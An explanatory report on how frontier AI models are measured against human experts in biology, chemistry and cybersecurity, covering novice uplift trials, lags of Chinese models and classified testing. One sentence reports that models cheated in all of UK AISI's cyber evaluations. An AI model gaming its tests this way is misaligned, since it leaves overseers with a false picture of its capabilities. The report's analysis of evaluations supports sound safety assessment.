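UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or comparable experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best one scored about 1.6 times as high as the experts, or roughly 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 1.9 times the experts' 44%, or a little over 80%. When the questions included photographs, experts scored between 42% and 64%, depending on the task, and models first overtook them in mid-2025.

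This design gives a direct ranking, but the ranking depends on who counts as an expert. UK AISI's group could include people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know the field's dangers well but seldom work in a laboratory. Language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still working on how to check their marking.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) compares models with a narrower group, virologists answering questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American think tank's report, gives an average human score of 22.6% and a score of 38.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

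The question format explains much of the specialists' low average of 22.6%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions that list four to ten statements and require the test-taker to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole question right about 23% of the time. At 85% per statement, the score would be about 38%. DeepSeek-R1's large lead could therefore come from a modest advantage on each statement.

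Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports results on the 107 of its 279 questions that don't need pictures, and describes these results as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In a related test on human pathogens, the experts behind the human score each answered only a subset of questions matched to their expertise, so they and the model didn't take quite the same test.

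### Tasks graded by experience and time

UK AISI grades each cybersecurity task by the experience a person would typically need to complete it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels in the 70-task set that the institute uses for comparisons over time.

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
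| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later the best models averaged 50%, and one had become the first to complete an expert task. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute changed its tasks during this period, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but no plausible change in difficulty would explain such a large rise.

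The grades are less precise than they look. The Trends Report equated apprentice level with less than one year of experience, rather than one to three years. As with the bar exam, a model that completes a task may lack the other skills of the person who would normally do it.

UK AISI also estimates time horizons with METR's method, but at an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

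By then the test was nearly too easy for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Without that limit, success rates were too high to fit a curve. The institute had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it had few human timings for the six longest.

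The institute's larger tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that these models can break into small, poorly defended networks once they have a foothold, but they are weak evidence about whether the models could break into a bank with a security team.

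Scores can overstate or understate a model's skill. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber evaluations, which can raise their scores, and that limits on computing lower them.

### People with and without a model

The third design compares what beginners can do with a model to what they can do with only a search engine, which is the comparison that matters for Mitre's "malicious mentor".

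Models help non-experts a lot when the task is to write laboratory instructions. When UK AISI tested this, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group with a model had.

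Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The novices could take much longer than the experts on some problems, up to 13 hours on the most involved, which may explain part of their lead over the experts. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers say this reduced the incentive to cheat, but it equally reduced the incentive to try hard, especially for novices without a model to do the work for them.

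The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps in practice, because the user may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a very different result for laboratory work. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks representing the skills needed to produce a virus. Half were randomly assigned to use leading models, with safety filters turned off, as well as the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

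The trial had nine successes in total, too few to rule out a considerable effect. The confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. Other results suggested that models helped modestly. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them mastered one basic technique, compared with 55.3% of the control group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

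*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests why written tests are misleading for laboratory work. An untrained person in a laboratory often lacks manual skill more than knowledge, and a correct written answer doesn't provide that skill. In Hong's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

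Participants may also have used the models badly. One of the trial's researchers notes in a METR post (2026) that 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to a model, though doing so might have helped them find their mistakes. UK AISI says that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. But the heavier users may have done better because they were keener, and heavier use didn't clearly predict success in Hong's trial.

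The trial also reflects the models of mid-2025, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Its result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, which is a good reason to trust such trials over intuition, but it doesn't show that the models of late 2026 would do no better.

### How far behind Chinese models are

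CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models compare machines with other machines and express the gap in months. The method comes from school testing, with models as the pupils and tasks as the exam questions:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for an American model of similar ability and counts the months between the two models' release dates.

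In spring 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. An extra 400 points means about ten times the odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months because it performed much like GPT-5, which was older by that amount.

DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made the lag look more like two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, but the figure still depends on its decision to give five subjects equal weight. For a later Chinese model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about six months overall but only four in cybersecurity.

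UK AISI also found, using its own tasks, that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by 6 to 10 months.

A lag in months can make a large difference in ability sound small, because a country four months behind can still lack the most important advance of the year. Mythos Preview was released between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit known software flaws, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

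In July the two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole range once in ten attempts, so a model well behind the best ones can still be dangerous to a weakly defended company.

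These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or shared with testers, so they can't show what either country keeps secret. They also don't show how China closed the gap. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Part of their report is in a classified annex.

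### Classified tests

American testing is becoming more secret too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities:

- the Treasury
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

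They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The order doesn't mention human experts, so the threshold might compare a model with people, with other models or with a list of feats. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

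Evaluators have good reasons to keep tests secret, because a published test of hacking or virology could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models on it. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to avoid helping attackers. But outsiders can't check whether the experts in a secret test were suitable, had enough time or were marked fairly. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help the developer but not the public.

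### From a test score to a threat

A low score used to be reassuring because a model that knew much less virology than virologists did probably couldn't help an amateur much. METR points out that companies relied on this argument until models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. High scores remove that reassurance but, as the laboratory trial shows, they don't mean that an amateur could now produce a weapon.

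Trials with novices also don't show how much a model could help trained scientists. Good advice might help a skilled team more than novices, because the team has the practical abilities that novices lack, or it might help less, because the team already knows most of it. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

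Despite these problems, a narrow comparison with experts is far easier to check than a claim about general human level. The claim that o3 outscored 94% of virologists specifies the people, the questions and the result, so another team could recruit more virologists and test it. The faults in narrow tests are also specific enough to fix. UK AISI, for example, plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges.

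### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had similar scores and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence for each ability separately.

There is strong evidence of a jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests, while newer, harder tests showed a difference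 between them.

Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark that was still hard enough, so it looked at practical results. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget, but Epoch AI found no public results from such a test.

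The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model performs on ordinary software. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

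Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is probably mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal to defenders with limited staff. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their work.

By late May, the early alarm about Mythos looked exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But only selected organisations had access to the model, and it had been out for little more than a month, so the lack of a disaster was weak evidence about what would happen if attackers had it. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase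 in successful attacks.
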